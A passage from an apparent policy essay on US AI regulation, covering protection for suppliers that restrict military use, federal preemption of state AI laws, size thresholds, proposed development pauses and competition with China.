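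A limit on the Pentagon would not protect a supplier that wanted stricter terms than the law requires. The Internet Governance Project argues for laws that shield companies from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands. Congress could, for instance, amend the supply-chain law so that an openly disclosed usage restriction doesn't count as manipulation. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could no longer use that law to make its contractors stop using the first.

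### Small firms, incumbents and China

Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). SB 53 avoids much of this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The original FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

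Companies of any size can still waste money on conflicting definitions and deadlines. Schruers' group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption. A strong federal minimum would give companies a common baseline and keep state protections, but some differences between states would remain.

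Size thresholds only partly address the worry that regulation favors incumbents. A new developer escapes the heaviest duties until it grows large enough to compete, and then has to hire the auditors and lawyers that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. A requirement to get approval before release would burden it more than a requirement to publish a policy. But a newcomer's model can be as dangerous as an established company's, and exempting newcomers would bring back the ethics tax for the companies that still had to comply. Charging developers for audits in proportion to their revenue would reduce the burden on newcomers without lowering the safety standard.

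A compulsory pause could entrench incumbents much more. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that under the House version, companies could not train or modify covered models or release new ones. The ban on new releases does not appear to cover models already on sale, so the company with the best one could keep selling it while its rivals could not catch up.

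Critics also warn that slowing American companies would help China. How strong this objection is depends on the rule. Publishing a safety policy costs very little for a company with billions in revenue, but American companies could lose their lead during a pause of several years that applied only in the United States. A law can also cover Chinese models sold where it applies, as the EU's does, but it is hard to enforce against a model anyone can download.

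Some safety rules would help the United States compete. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, and suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. That would slow American companies but also make it harder for China to get their best models without paying to develop them.
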